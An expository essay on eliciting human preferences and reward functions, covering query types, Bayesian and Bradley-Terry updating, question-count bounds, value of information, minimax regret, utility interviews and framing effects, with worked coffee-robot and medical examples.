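# Learning a goal by asking questions, and how many questions it takes

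## What eliciting a reward means, and why the questions add up

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that an adviser or a machine can decide on their behalf. Its uses range from product websites to clinical decisions, as Boutilier noted in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002). When the machine acts in many steps, as a robot does, the questions are used to learn a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action so that higher totals mean behaviour closer to the person's goal. Eliciting a reward means recovering enough of that rule from the answers for the machine to act well. Each answer reveals little, so a goal with many independent parts can take hundreds of answers to learn.

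Suppose a household robot carries coffee from the kitchen counter to its owner's desk. At any moment the robot is in some state, such as holding a full mug with a laptop in front of it and a person to its left. It then takes an action, such as going straight on, slowing down or waiting. A state and an action together form a state-action pair, and the reward function gives each pair a number. Swinging a full mug over the laptop might get 5 out of 100, and a slow detour 80. A policy is a rule that says what to do in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that a short clip of the moving robot would show.

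Engineers write such a problem down as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state, the chances of the various starting states, the reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the condition that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever happened earlier. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues set out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the return of a trajectory τ, meaning its total reward, is

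R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ·r(s₁, a₁) + γ²·r(s₂, a₂) + …

and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return. Test runs can supply the chances of the next state. Only the owner can supply r.

Writing r down is hard for an owner. Regan and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that people find it extremely hard to put precise numbers on the strength of their preferences. The owner would need a number for every pair of state and action, so ten states and five actions would require 50. People may also confuse immediate reward with long-term value. For example, standing beside the desk with the mug seems good, but it is valuable only because the robot can set the mug down next. The owner could instead carry the coffee while the robot watches, but a demonstration generally leaves the reward uncertain, and Kaufmann and colleagues add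 that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

### Kinds of question

A query is one question put to a person, together with its permitted answers. Five kinds cover most of the field.

| Query | Sample question from the coffee robot | Permitted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct number | "From 0 to 100, how good is it to carry a full mug over the laptop?" | Any number from 0 to 100 |
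| Bound | "Is carrying a full mug over the laptop worth at least 50?" | Yes or no |
| Comparison | "Which of these two clips shows the better delivery?" | The first or the second |
| Ranking | "Put these five clips in order, best first." | Any order of the five |
| Open question | "What matters to you when coffee comes to your desk?" | Anything the owner cares to say |

A figure like 50 means nothing until the scale is anchored, which decision analysts do with a lottery. If the best possible outcome is worth 100 and the worst 0, then an outcome is worth at least 50 when the person would rather have it for certain than toss a fair coin between the best and the worst. Regan and Boutilier chose bound queries over asking for exact numbers partly because a yes or no is easier for the person to give.

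In a comparison, a person picks the better of two options and doesn't have to give a number. The options can be clips of a robot or plain outcomes. *Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* gives the example of a robotic car that asks its passenger whether arriving ten minutes sooner is better than saving a dollar. Kaufmann and colleagues judge comparisons easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency, but each one conveys relatively little information. A ranking conveys more but takes more thought.

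Language models made open questions practical for machines. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model interviews the user of a kitchen and home robot within a fixed limit on messages, then turns the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as always serving drinks cold. People can also teach by correcting or demonstrating a movement. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses one notation for ratings, comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and descriptions, treating each as a choice the person makes from a set of options.

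### How an answer changes what the machine knows

The simplest way to use an answer is to rule out every reward function that contradicts it. Suppose the reward for carrying the mug over the laptop could be anywhere from 0 to 100. If the owner says it is below 50, the range shrinks to 0–50. Asking whether it is below 25 halves the range again, and after three such questions one eighth of the original range remains.

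Comparisons work the same way in more dimensions. Designers often build the reward from features, which are measured properties of behaviour such as speed or distance to an obstacle. The return is then a weighted sum, R(τ) = w·φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists the feature totals of trajectory τ and w lists the unknown weights. If the owner prefers clip A to clip B, the weights must satisfy w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0, which is a flat cut through the space of possible weights. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot crossing a grid that has a rug in it. A person sees one path over the rug and one around it, and picks the path around. This choice rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, but it leaves the weight on reaching the goal as uncertain as before, because both paths end there.

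Striking out has an obvious weakness. One careless answer removes the true reward for good. The usual remedy is to keep a probability for each candidate reward and to update it by Bayes' rule:

P(r | answer) = P(answer | r) × P(r) / P(answer)

Here P(r) is the probability before the answer, and P(answer | r) is the chance that a person with reward r would give that answer. Boutilier used the simplest model of an unreliable person, which has one fixed rate of false yeses and another of false noes. Suppose the reward has eight possible levels, each with probability 0.125, and the owner answers wrongly one time in ten. The robot asks whether the level is in the top half, and the owner says yes. The probability of each of the top four levels rises to 0.225, and that of each of the bottom four falls to 0.025. Because no level has been ruled out, the lower levels can become more probable again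 if a later answer favors them.

A fixed error rate is a poor fit for comparisons, since people rarely confuse a spill with a clean delivery but may well hesitate between two clean deliveries. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard choice, therefore makes the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A and B have equal returns, the chance that the person chooses A is 50 per cent. An advantage of 1 for A raises it to 73 per cent, and an advantage of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Engineers use the same formula to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which behaviour a person prefers and whose output then serves as the reward. They adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

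Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to almost any kind of answer. They treat an answer as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward) and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. As β goes to infinity, the person stops making mistakes, and Bayes' rule again simply strikes out every reward under which another option would have been better. A sentence can also be treated as a choice if the designer links it to trajectories. "Keep away from the laptop" stands for all the paths that do so, and choosing that sentence over others is evidence that those paths have high reward on average. The risk is that the designer gets the set of options wrong. The alternatives are known when a person compares two clips on a screen, but with a sentence the designer has to guess what else the owner might have said.

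The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people notice the differences that matter to them. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) multiplies the reward difference by an attention factor that varies from question to question. An even split of answers can then mean either that the clips are about equally good or that one is much worse in a way that is hard to see. Bradley-Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward, and the answers alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Xing found that 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between the outputs of two chatbots, contained more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce. No single reward scale can represent such a circle. Limited attention could explain the excess, but so could pooling voters with different tastes.

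### Counting the questions

Information theory gives a minimum for the number of questions. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The uncertainty about a quantity, called its entropy, is H = −Σ p·log₂ p bits, summed over the possible values, where p is the probability of each value. Identifying the value takes at least H yes/no questions on average, and the best strategy needs at most H + 1 on average if it can ask any yes/no question. *Twenty (simple) questions* (Dagan, Filmus and colleagues, 2016) restates this classical result.

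The robot with ten states and five actions has 50 reward numbers. If the owner's answers must place each number at one of eight equally likely levels, and the numbers are independent, then each number holds log₂ 8 = 3 bits and the whole reward function holds 150. **At least 150 yes/no questions are necessary on average**, because there are 8⁵⁰ possible reward functions and no yes/no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Bound queries need exactly 150, since three of them narrow each number from eight levels to one.

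Mistakes raise the minimum. If a random fraction p of answers is wrong, each answer carries at most

I(p) = 1 + p·log₂ p + (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. For one wrong answer in ten this comes to about 0.53, and 150 / 0.53 gives a minimum of about 283 questions. That figure is for recovery with near certainty, since no method can always be right when any answer may be false.

Reaching 283 questions in practice is difficult. A robot might ask each of the 150 questions several times and take the majority answer. With three rounds, or 450 questions, each majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, so the chance that all 150 are right is only about 1.4 per cent. Nine rounds, or 1,350 questions, raise it to about 87 per cent. Better schemes repeat only the questions whose answers are still in doubt. For the related task of sorting a long list by comparisons, Gu and Xu (2023) proved in *Optimal Bounds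 for Noisy Sorting* that the best scheme at the same error rate needs about 2.28 times as many comparisons as sorting without errors, where the bit count alone would give 1.88. Their result assumes that errors are independent, even when a comparison is repeated. An owner who misjudges a clip once may well misjudge it again, and if a method may compare each pair only once, near-certain sorting of the whole list becomes impossible.

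Three quantities set the total:

minimum number of questions ≈ (independent numbers × bits of precision per number) / (bits per answer)

A method's query complexity is the number of queries it needs to reach a stated accuracy. Every later method for lowering query complexity changes at least one of these quantities.

The number of independent parts usually matters most, because the total grows in proportion to it. In one simulated task from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm carries a coffee cup and four features matter: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to the person and how upright the cup stays. Specifying four weights at eight levels each takes 12 bits instead of 150. The scene also contains four irrelevant objects, and a robot that also has to learn a weight for each of them needs 24 bits. But if the owner cares about noise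 and the list of features omits it, no number of answers about the other features will reveal that.

Greater precision adds comparatively few questions. Going from eight levels to sixteen doubles the precision of each number but adds only one bit, so the 50-number robot needs 200 questions instead of 150. Prior knowledge reduces the bits per number. If one of the eight levels has probability one half and the other seven split the rest equally, each number holds about 2.4 bits, and the total falls from 150 questions to about 120.

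Information per answer depends on both the question and the person. A yes/no question whose answer is already predictable carries almost nothing. Many systems therefore choose the query with the highest information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty about the reward from asking it:

information gain = H(reward now) − expected H(reward after the answer)

Merker and colleagues combine this criterion with a diagnosis of which features the person neglected in earlier demonstrations. Their robot starts with high certainty about the weights of the well-taught features, low certainty about those of the neglected ones, and near certainty that the irrelevant ones have no weight. The most informative pairs of clips are therefore those that differ in the neglected features. The robot also tells the person which features to look at. In simulation, the corrected starting point beat the usual one by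 up to 30.8 per cent when queries were few, and in a user study the starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward. Directing people's attention can help because, by Xing's calculation, the information in an answer is proportional to the square of attention when attention is low, so halving attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better.

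A question with more than two possible answers can yield more than one bit. Ranking five clips can yield up to 6.9 bits, because there are 120 possible orders. But ranking also takes the person more effort, since sorting five clips by comparing them in pairs takes seven comparisons in the worst case, whether the robot asks for each one or the person makes them silently. The number of queries can therefore misstate the effort. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of household robots that learn about their users' belongings, cites an earlier comparison in which robot questions improved learning without significantly shortening the time people spent teaching.

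### Effort against accuracy

All of these counts assume that the machine needs the whole reward function to the stated precision. Reward identification means recovering the reward everywhere, up to changes that leave all the person's preferences the same, such as adding the same constant to the return of every trajectory. A robot that only has to bring coffee often needs to know less. If it never has reason to carry a mug through the bathroom, the reward for doing so doesn't affect what it should do. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on problems with 50 reward numbers, fewer than 100 bound queries on average were enough to find a provably best policy.

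Stopping early has a price, which researchers measure as regret: the value lost by following a chosen policy instead of the best one under the true reward. Writing V(π, r) for the expected return of policy π under reward r,

regret(π, r) = V(best policy for r, r) − V(π, r)

The sensible aim is then to keep a sum small:

total cost = c(q₁) + c(q₂) + … + c(qₙ) + loss from acting on an imperfect goal

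Boutilier gives each question q a cost c(q), which can stand for the owner's time, the mental burden or the computation needed to answer. More questions raise the first part of the sum and tend to lower the last. How many are worth asking depends on the stakes. An owner who will drink the coffee either way may tolerate two questions, while a patient choosing between treatments may gladly answer fifty.

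The machine cannot compute its regret exactly, because the true reward is the very thing it lacks. One substitute is the average over the rewards that remain plausible. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, stop asking when this expected loss falls below a preset threshold. A more cautious substitute is minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret attainable when the true reward could be any that fits the answers so far:

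minimax regret = min over policies π of [ max over remaining rewards r of regret(π, r) ]

*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that keeps asking questions until the worst-case regret is acceptable or further questions would be too burdensome. Calculating average regret requires credible prior probabilities for the possible rewards. Using worst-case regret avoids this requirement and gives a guaranteed upper limit on regret, but it may prolong the interview because of a reward that hardly anyone has.

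Either way, the machine has to decide whether to ask another question. The natural test compares the burden of asking with the question's value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the final decision. Boutilier showed that this test can stop the questioning too soon. Suppose a detour is the better route only if the owner worries about the laptop and also does not mind waiting, and the robot assigns each a low probability. Neither answer alone would change the route, so each question has no value by itself and the robot asks neither, even though the two answers together could have changed its decision.

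## Interviews about utilities, from 1947 to 2006

The lottery that gives meaning to a figure like 50 out of 100 comes from economics. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved under what conditions numbers can represent a person's choices among risky options. Economists call these numbers utilities. A utility belongs to a final outcome, such as a state of health or a house, whereas a reward belongs to one step along the way. Decision analysts, who help people with hard choices in medicine, business and government, based interviews on this proof. Around 2000, computer scientists began looking for ways to shorten these interviews.

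### The standard gamble

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that a person can rank any two options and never ranks options in a circle. They also assumed that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Their independence condition, which later caused the most trouble, requires that someone who prefers A to B still does so when the same chance of a third outcome is added to both.

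A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The zero and the unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so an interviewer can set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0.

In a standard gamble, the interviewer offers a choice between some outcome for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. The interviewer then varies p until the person doesn't mind which they get. At that point the two sides have equal expected utility, so

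u(outcome) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

A patient has a painful knee. The best outcome is a healthy knee and the worst is never walking again. The interviewer describes an imaginary treatment that cures the knee with probability p and otherwise leaves the patient unable to walk. The patient accepts it at p = 0.95, refuses at 0.5 and 0.75, accepts at 0.85, and cannot decide at 0.8. The painful knee therefore has a utility of 0.8.

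The patient can use that number to decide whether to have an actual operation. Suppose the operation has a 70 per cent chance of producing a healthy knee, a 20 per cent chance of changing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of ending the patient's ability to walk. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.86. This is higher than the 0.8 for living with the painful knee, so the patient should have the operation.

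Chajewska and colleagues write that interviewers change p by halving the range, by alternating between high and low values, or, most commonly, by lowering it in small steps. People answer least reliably when p is close to their point of indifference, which is where every such search ends. Each outcome also needs its own series of questions.

### Outcomes with many attributes

A knee has a few possible states, but a house or a car combines many attributes. Boutilier's lecture slides on configuring a car illustrate an explicit list of utilities, with 0.82 for a silver Toyota Prius, 1.0 for a black Acura TL and 0.96 for a blue one. Ten attributes with four values each make 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. An interview that spent one minute on each would take about two years without a break.

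Analysts usually avoid this by assuming that utility is additive, meaning that each attribute contributes its own amount whatever the others are:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λ₁₀v₁₀(x₁₀)

Here vᵢ is a local value, from 0 for the worst level of attribute i to 1 for its best, and the weight λᵢ measures how much that attribute matters overall. Each attribute has two levels between its worst and its best, so there are 20 local values to find. The ten weights must add up to 1, so only nine are free. The person therefore has to supply 29 numbers instead of about a million. If each number is specified to one of eight values, it takes three yes/no questions to find, or 87 questions in total.

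The interviewer asks different questions to find each group of numbers. A local question concerns one attribute: "If everything else about the house stays the same, would you rather have three bedrooms for certain, or a 60 per cent chance of four and a 40 per cent chance of one?" To find the weights, the interviewer describes a whole house with the best level of one attribute and the worst level of all the others, then asks the person to compare it with a lottery between the best and worst houses overall. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* recommends local questions where possible, because people have difficulty weighing more than five or six attributes at once. Using houses that differ from the standard one in only one attribute makes the whole-house questions easier.

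Additivity fails when the value of one attribute depends on another. A large yard matters less to a family that lives beside a park, as in these invented utilities:

| | No park nearby | Park nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Small yard | 0 | 0.25 |
| Large yard | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The large yard adds 0.30 without a park and only 0.10 with one, so no single number for "large yard" can be right in both columns. An interviewer can test for this with two coin tosses. The first gives either a large yard with a park or a small yard without one. The second gives either a large yard without a park or a small yard with one. Each toss gives a half chance of a large yard and a half chance of a park, so a person with additive utility must be indifferent between them. This family values the first at 0.175 and the second at 0.275.

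Generalised additive models, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced in 1967, add up contributions from small groups of attributes, and the groups may overlap. One group might be yard and park, and another yard, fence and pool. If ten four-valued attributes form a chain of nine overlapping pairs, each pair needs a table of 16 entries, which makes 144 in total. That is about five times the 29 numbers in the additive model, but far fewer than the million or so needed to list a utility for every possible outcome.

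Overlap makes the questions harder to word. An interviewer could add 0.1 to every large-yard entry in the first table and subtract 0.1 from every large-yard entry in the second, and every house's total utility would stay the same. A single entry therefore has no meaning of its own, so a person cannot sensibly report it. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* addresses this by holding the neighbouring attributes at fixed reference levels during each local question. For a question about yard and park, the person might have to assume that the house has no fence and no pool. The utilities of two whole outcomes per group then put the tables on a common scale.

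Someone also has to decide which attributes belong together. *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) takes the groups as given and leaves open how to elicit them. A wrong grouping does the same kind of damage as a missing feature in a robot's reward.

### Asking only what the decision needs

The interviewer in the knee example did not need to find the exact utility of 0.8. If the painful knee has utility u, the operation is worth 0.7 + 0.2u, which exceeds u whenever u is below 0.875. The interviewer could therefore have asked a single question, whether the patient would rather keep the painful knee than take an 87.5 per cent chance of a cure and a 12.5 per cent chance of never walking.

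Finding such questions automatically requires some way of scoring them before the answers come in. Chajewska and colleagues treated the patient's utility function as a random draw from a population of similar patients, whose recorded utilities supply the prior probabilities. They could then calculate the expected value of information of a question q:

EVOI(q) = Σ P(answer) × MEU(after that answer) − MEU(now)

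The sum runs over the possible answers, and MEU (maximum expected utility) is the expected utility of the best decision given current beliefs. Suppose u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Its average is 0.75, so the operation looks best, with an expected utility of 0.85. Two possible questions compare as follows.

| Question | Chance of yes | Best decision after yes | Best decision after no | EVOI |
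|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is u at least 0.75? | 50% | Either, worth 0.875 | Operate, worth 0.825 | 0 |
| Is u at least 0.875? | 25% | Leave the knee, worth 0.9375 | Operate, worth 0.8375 | 0.0125 |

The second question is the one worth asking, because its answer could change the surgeon's advice, while neither answer to the first would. A system that maximised information gain would still choose the first, because it halves the range and so yields one bit, compared with 0.81 bits for the second.

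Chajewska and colleagues proved that the best place to split an outcome's range is always a point where two strategies have equal expected utility, as at 0.875 here, so a program needs to check only a limited number of these points instead of every value between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent or jointly follow a bell curve. For more complicated priors, and once answers have cut the bell curve into strips, the program uses an approximation.

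They tried the method on prenatal testing. A pregnant woman can have chorionic villus sampling, amniocentesis or no test, and must then decide whether to continue the pregnancy. Both tests detect chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling raises it more, but is more accurate and can be done earlier. The decision model had 108 outcomes. Clinicians commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best choice depended heavily on how each woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

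Chajewska and colleagues used the utilities of 51 pregnant women, which other researchers had elicited for an earlier study. They estimated the prior from four fifths of the women and tested the questioning on the rest, repeating this until every woman had served as a test case. With a looser stopping threshold, the program asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on the scale from 0 to 1. A stricter threshold raised the average number of questions to between 5.9 and 9.0 and lowered the average loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. The largest single loss was 0.28 under the looser threshold and 0.087 under the stricter one.

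These counts are low for 108 outcomes because only a few decisions were available and the program started with a prior based on similar women's utilities. With data from only 51 women, though, the researchers could not reliably estimate how one utility varies with another, so they reported results for a prior that treated the utilities as independent.

Their program looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon, like the coffee robot with its detour. In 2002 Boutilier proposed planning the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner cannot see the state directly. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The planner can either ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a decision, which ends the process. The value of a question includes the value of the best questions that could follow it.

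Boutilier's test case has seven outcomes. The user loves two neighbouring outcomes among the first six, with a utility of about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, at about 0.05 each. The system does not know which of six possible pairs the user loves. It can choose one of six coin tosses, each between two neighbouring outcomes, or take the seventh outcome, which is safe and worth about 0.75. Without any questions, each coin toss has an expected utility of 0.35. If the system learns that the user loves one particular outcome, the best coin toss is still worth only 0.725. No single answer makes a coin toss better than the safe choice, so a program that looks one question ahead asks nothing and takes the 0.75. The planner can ask two or three questions, with a penalty of 0.02 each, and pick the coin toss worth 0.95.

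Planning ahead takes a lot of computation. For a problem with only four outcomes, the main calculation took about 3.3 hours on a 2002 computer, although choosing a question during the interview then took hundredths of a second. Boutilier's approximations were also loose enough that the program often got into loops or asked pointless questions. Looking one step ahead remained the practical choice for larger problems, despite the trap.

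### Guarantees without a prior

Without a database of similar people to supply a prior, a program can use minimax regret, which requires only upper and lower limits on the utilities. If the surgeon knows only that u lies between 0.5 and 1, operating could be at most 0.1 worse than the best choice, if u is 1. Leaving the knee alone could be as much as 0.3 worse, if u is 0.5. The cautious advice is to operate, because the largest possible loss is smaller. Wang and Boutilier used this criterion in 2003 to choose standard-gamble questions. Boutilier and colleagues then extended it to a buyer's single choice among billions of product configurations, and it was later extended to sequences of actions.

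For a product x and a rival x′, the pairwise regret is the most that x′ could be better than x under any utility function still possible. When the utility is a sum of tables with limits on each entry, this is easy to calculate:

R(x, x′) = Σ over tables k of [upper limit for x′ in table k − lower limit for x in table k]

A table contributes nothing if the two products have the same entry in it. The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any rival, and the system recommends the product with the smallest maximum regret.

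The program works with a short list of rivals, because comparing every product with every rival would be impractical. It finds the best product against the list, searches for the rival that would make this choice look worst, and adds that rival to the list. It repeats these steps until the search finds nothing worse, at which point the answer is exact. In a car-rental problem with 61,917,360,000 configurations, the program needed only 63 rivals and 15 seconds.

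Boutilier and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the next yes/no question. The simplest is to find the table entry with the widest gap between its limits and ask whether the true value is above the midpoint. This guarantees that the regret is at most ε after about n × log₂(m/ε) questions, where n is the number of entries and m is the initial total uncertainty. But many of the questions are about entries that matter only for products nobody can buy. A more selective strategy is to halve the widest gap among only the entries that describe the currently recommended product and its worst rival.

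They tested the strategies on simulated users, averaging over 45 trials. In the car-rental problem, the selective strategy cut the maximum regret from about 18 per cent of the best possible utility to under 2 per cent in 80 questions, and to almost zero within 160. The article gives the number of utility entries for this problem as 435 in one place and 150 in another, so it is hard to tell how many questions the strategy saved. The house-buying problem had 20 attributes, 47,775,744 configurations and 160 entries. There the selective strategy cut regret from 40 per cent to under 5 per cent in about 120 questions, whereas finding all 160 entries at eight levels each would have taken 480. Asking about the widest gap everywhere did noticeably worse in both problems.

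The exact version of the selective strategy took 83 seconds to choose each car-rental question, but stopping the calculation after five seconds produced questions that were practically as good. A simpler rule, based on the products with the highest upper and lower limits on their utility, took a tenth of a second and did nearly as well.

An interview of 120 questions is still long for someone choosing a house, let alone a rental car. Boutilier and colleagues concede that 160 may be too many for ordinary consumer choices but defend it for high-stakes ones. They also report that clients in procurement, where companies choose among suppliers' bids, want a guaranteed limit on how much money a better choice could have saved them. A low average loss doesn't rule out a large loss for a particular client. The prenatal study averaged only a few questions, but that doesn't show that its method is faster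 in general. Its program chose among a few medical strategies and had a prior to help it, while the house-buying program chose among almost 48 million configurations and had only the limits to go on.

### When the answer depends on the question

Any mistakes made by the simulated people in these experiments were random, whereas real people's mistakes are systematic. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. Four fifths took the certain sum. The same people then chose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and 65 per cent chose the larger prize. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so independence requires people to choose the same prize both times. Kahneman and Tversky called the tendency to give extra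 weight to a sure outcome the certainty effect.

A standard gamble always has a sure outcome on one side, so the effect pushes the measured utility up. On the curve that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a typical person gives a 95 per cent chance of a gain a weight of only about 0.79. A patient who values the painful knee at 0.8 but weighs chances in this way would require a cure rate of about 95 per cent, and the interviewer would record a utility of 0.95. That is above 0.875, so the advice would change from operating to leaving the knee alone.

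People can reverse their preferences when the form of the question changes. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported in 1971 that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small win over one with a low chance of a large win, but ask a higher price to sell the second. In their first experiment, 127 of 173 participants did this every time they chose the safer bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments, ran their own in 1979 with real money and better controls, and found the reversals again. A machine that treated both choices and prices as measurements of one fixed utility would get contradictory answers about which bet a person prefers.

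Medical interviews have similar problems. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, that many people answer inconsistently even after training, and that the final utility depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities.

Slovic and others drew a stronger conclusion, which Slovic set out in 1995 in *The Construction of Preference*. They argued that people often have no stored value for an unfamiliar outcome and construct one when asked, using whatever the question makes prominent, such as a price or a probability. This is a more serious objection than random mistakes, because repeating a question averages out those mistakes but can't recover a value that didn't exist before the interview. The objection is strongest for choices people face once, like a prenatal test, and weaker for familiar ones,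 like the size of a rental car.

Decision analysts mostly accept the evidence and treat the interview as a way to help people form a preference as well as to measure it. They often use consistency checks, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook made a standard step. Suppose the knee patient also values walking with crutches at 0.6. Someone who weighs chances along the 1992 curve would report about 0.80 for the crutches and 0.95 for the painful knee. A third question offers a choice between the crutches for certain and a lottery between the painful knee and never walking. If the first two reports are right, the patient should be indifferent when the chance of the painful knee is 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84. But the same weighting of chances leads the patient to say about 0.93. The analyst can show the patient the conflict and ask which answers they want to change, although the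 check doesn't show which of the three is wrong.

Their other main tool is the coarse question. An analyst who only needs to know whether u is above 0.875 can tolerate a lot of distortion. A patient who values the painful knee at 0.5 would report about 0.65 on the same curve and get the same advice. Distortion changes the decision only for patients near the threshold, where the two choices are almost equally good. The patient at 0.8 loses 0.06 in utility by following the wrong advice. In the prenatal study, the program's first question was on average 0.41 away from the woman's point of indifference and its second 0.21, so most early questions were easy. Coarse questions are a good answer to moderate distortion but a weaker one to preference reversals, where the form of the question can decide which option wins.

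Analysts can also remove the sure outcome by using the trade-off method, which keeps the probabilities fixed and varies the prizes. Suppose one coin toss pays £1,000 for heads and £100 for tails, and another pays nothing for tails. The interviewer asks how much the second must pay for heads to be equally attractive, and the person might say £1,200. The interviewer then repeats the question with £1,200 in place of £1,000, and the person says £1,450. Both increases compensate for losing the same £100, so the steps from £1,000 to £1,200 and from £1,200 to £1,450 must be equal in utility. This holds however the person weighs a half chance, because the weight is the same in both questions and cancels. The method works only for outcomes that come in amounts, such as money or years of life, so it can't be used for attributes such as the colour of a car.

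All these safeguards conflict with the aim of asking as few questions as possible. Boutilier and colleagues set framing and constructed preferences aside, and point out that their strategies never ask a question to which a person could give an inconsistent answer. Every answer therefore narrows the limits, but the system cannot detect a contradiction. To do so, it would have to ask a question whose answer it can already predict from earlier ones, and that question has an expected value of zero if the person is assumed to make no mistakes.

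## Asking for rewards in sequential tasks, from 2009

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier extended the interview methods from single choices, such as buying a house, to tasks in which a robot makes a choice at every step and each choice affects which situations it will face next. Their program keeps an upper and a lower limit for every reward and mostly asks about the rewards that could change the best policy.

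One difficulty is the number of rewards, since every state-action pair has its own. A small task that Regan and Boutilier used as a test, sharing computing resources between two servers, has 90 states and 10 actions, and so 900 rewards.

The other difficulty is that people confuse immediate reward with long-term value, which can stop a robot from doing its job. Suppose the coffee robot earns a reward of 10 for setting the mug down on the desk, which ends the job, and nothing for standing beside the desk with the mug. With a discount factor of 0.95, standing there has a long-term value of 9.5, because the robot can set the mug down at the next step. The robot asks whether standing beside the desk is worth at least 5, and the owner, thinking of the coming delivery, says yes. The robot then counts a reward of at least 5 for every step it spends there. By its calculation, standing still forever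 would earn at least 5 / (1 − 0.95) = 100, compared with 10 for setting the mug down, so it never delivers the coffee.

There is some evidence that people do judge this way when they compare clips. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a set of human comparisons that fit a regret model, in which people judge how far the behaviour in a clip departs from the best possible behaviour, better than a model in which they add up the clip's rewards. If people judge by regret, a program built on the assumption that they add up rewards will learn roughly how much worse each action is than the best one available, including future consequences, and treat that as the reward. Regan and Boutilier recognised the problem but did not address it, so their method treats every answer as a statement about immediate reward.

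### Regret over a whole policy

The program asks only bound queries. It can ask about any state-action pair, including ones the robot has never experienced. An answer of "I'm not sure" still helps, because it indicates that the reward is close to the number in the question.

To compare policies, the program calculates how often each policy will visit each state-action pair, counting later visits for less. With a discount factor of 0.95, a visit that is certain to happen counts as 1 at the first step and 0.81 at the fifth. If the fifth-step visit has only an even chance of happening, it counts as 0.41. These visit counts, written f, determine the policy. Its expected return is r·f, the sum of each reward multiplied by its visit count.

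With visit counts, Regan and Boutilier can write minimax regret in three stages, where g stands for the visit counts of a rival policy:

regret(f, r) = max over policies g of (r·g) − r·f

maximum regret(f) = max over remaining rewards r of regret(f, r)

minimax regret = min over policies f of maximum regret(f)

The smallest case has one state and two actions, of which the robot must choose one outright. Action a is worth between 0 and 10, and action b between 4 and 6. If the robot chooses a, it could get 0 when b was worth 6. If it chooses b, it could get 4 when a was worth 10. Either way, it could get 6 less than the better action was worth. The table shows what each of two questions would do.

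| Answer | Range of a | Range of b | Most the robot can lose with a | Most it can lose with b | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0–10 | 4–6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| a is at least 5 | 5–10 | 4–6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| a is below 5 | 0–5 | 4–6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| b is at least 5 | 0–10 | 5–6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| b is below 5 | 0–10 | 4–5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

Both questions yield one bit, but asking about a cuts the minimax regret from 6 to 1, while asking about b cuts it only to 5.

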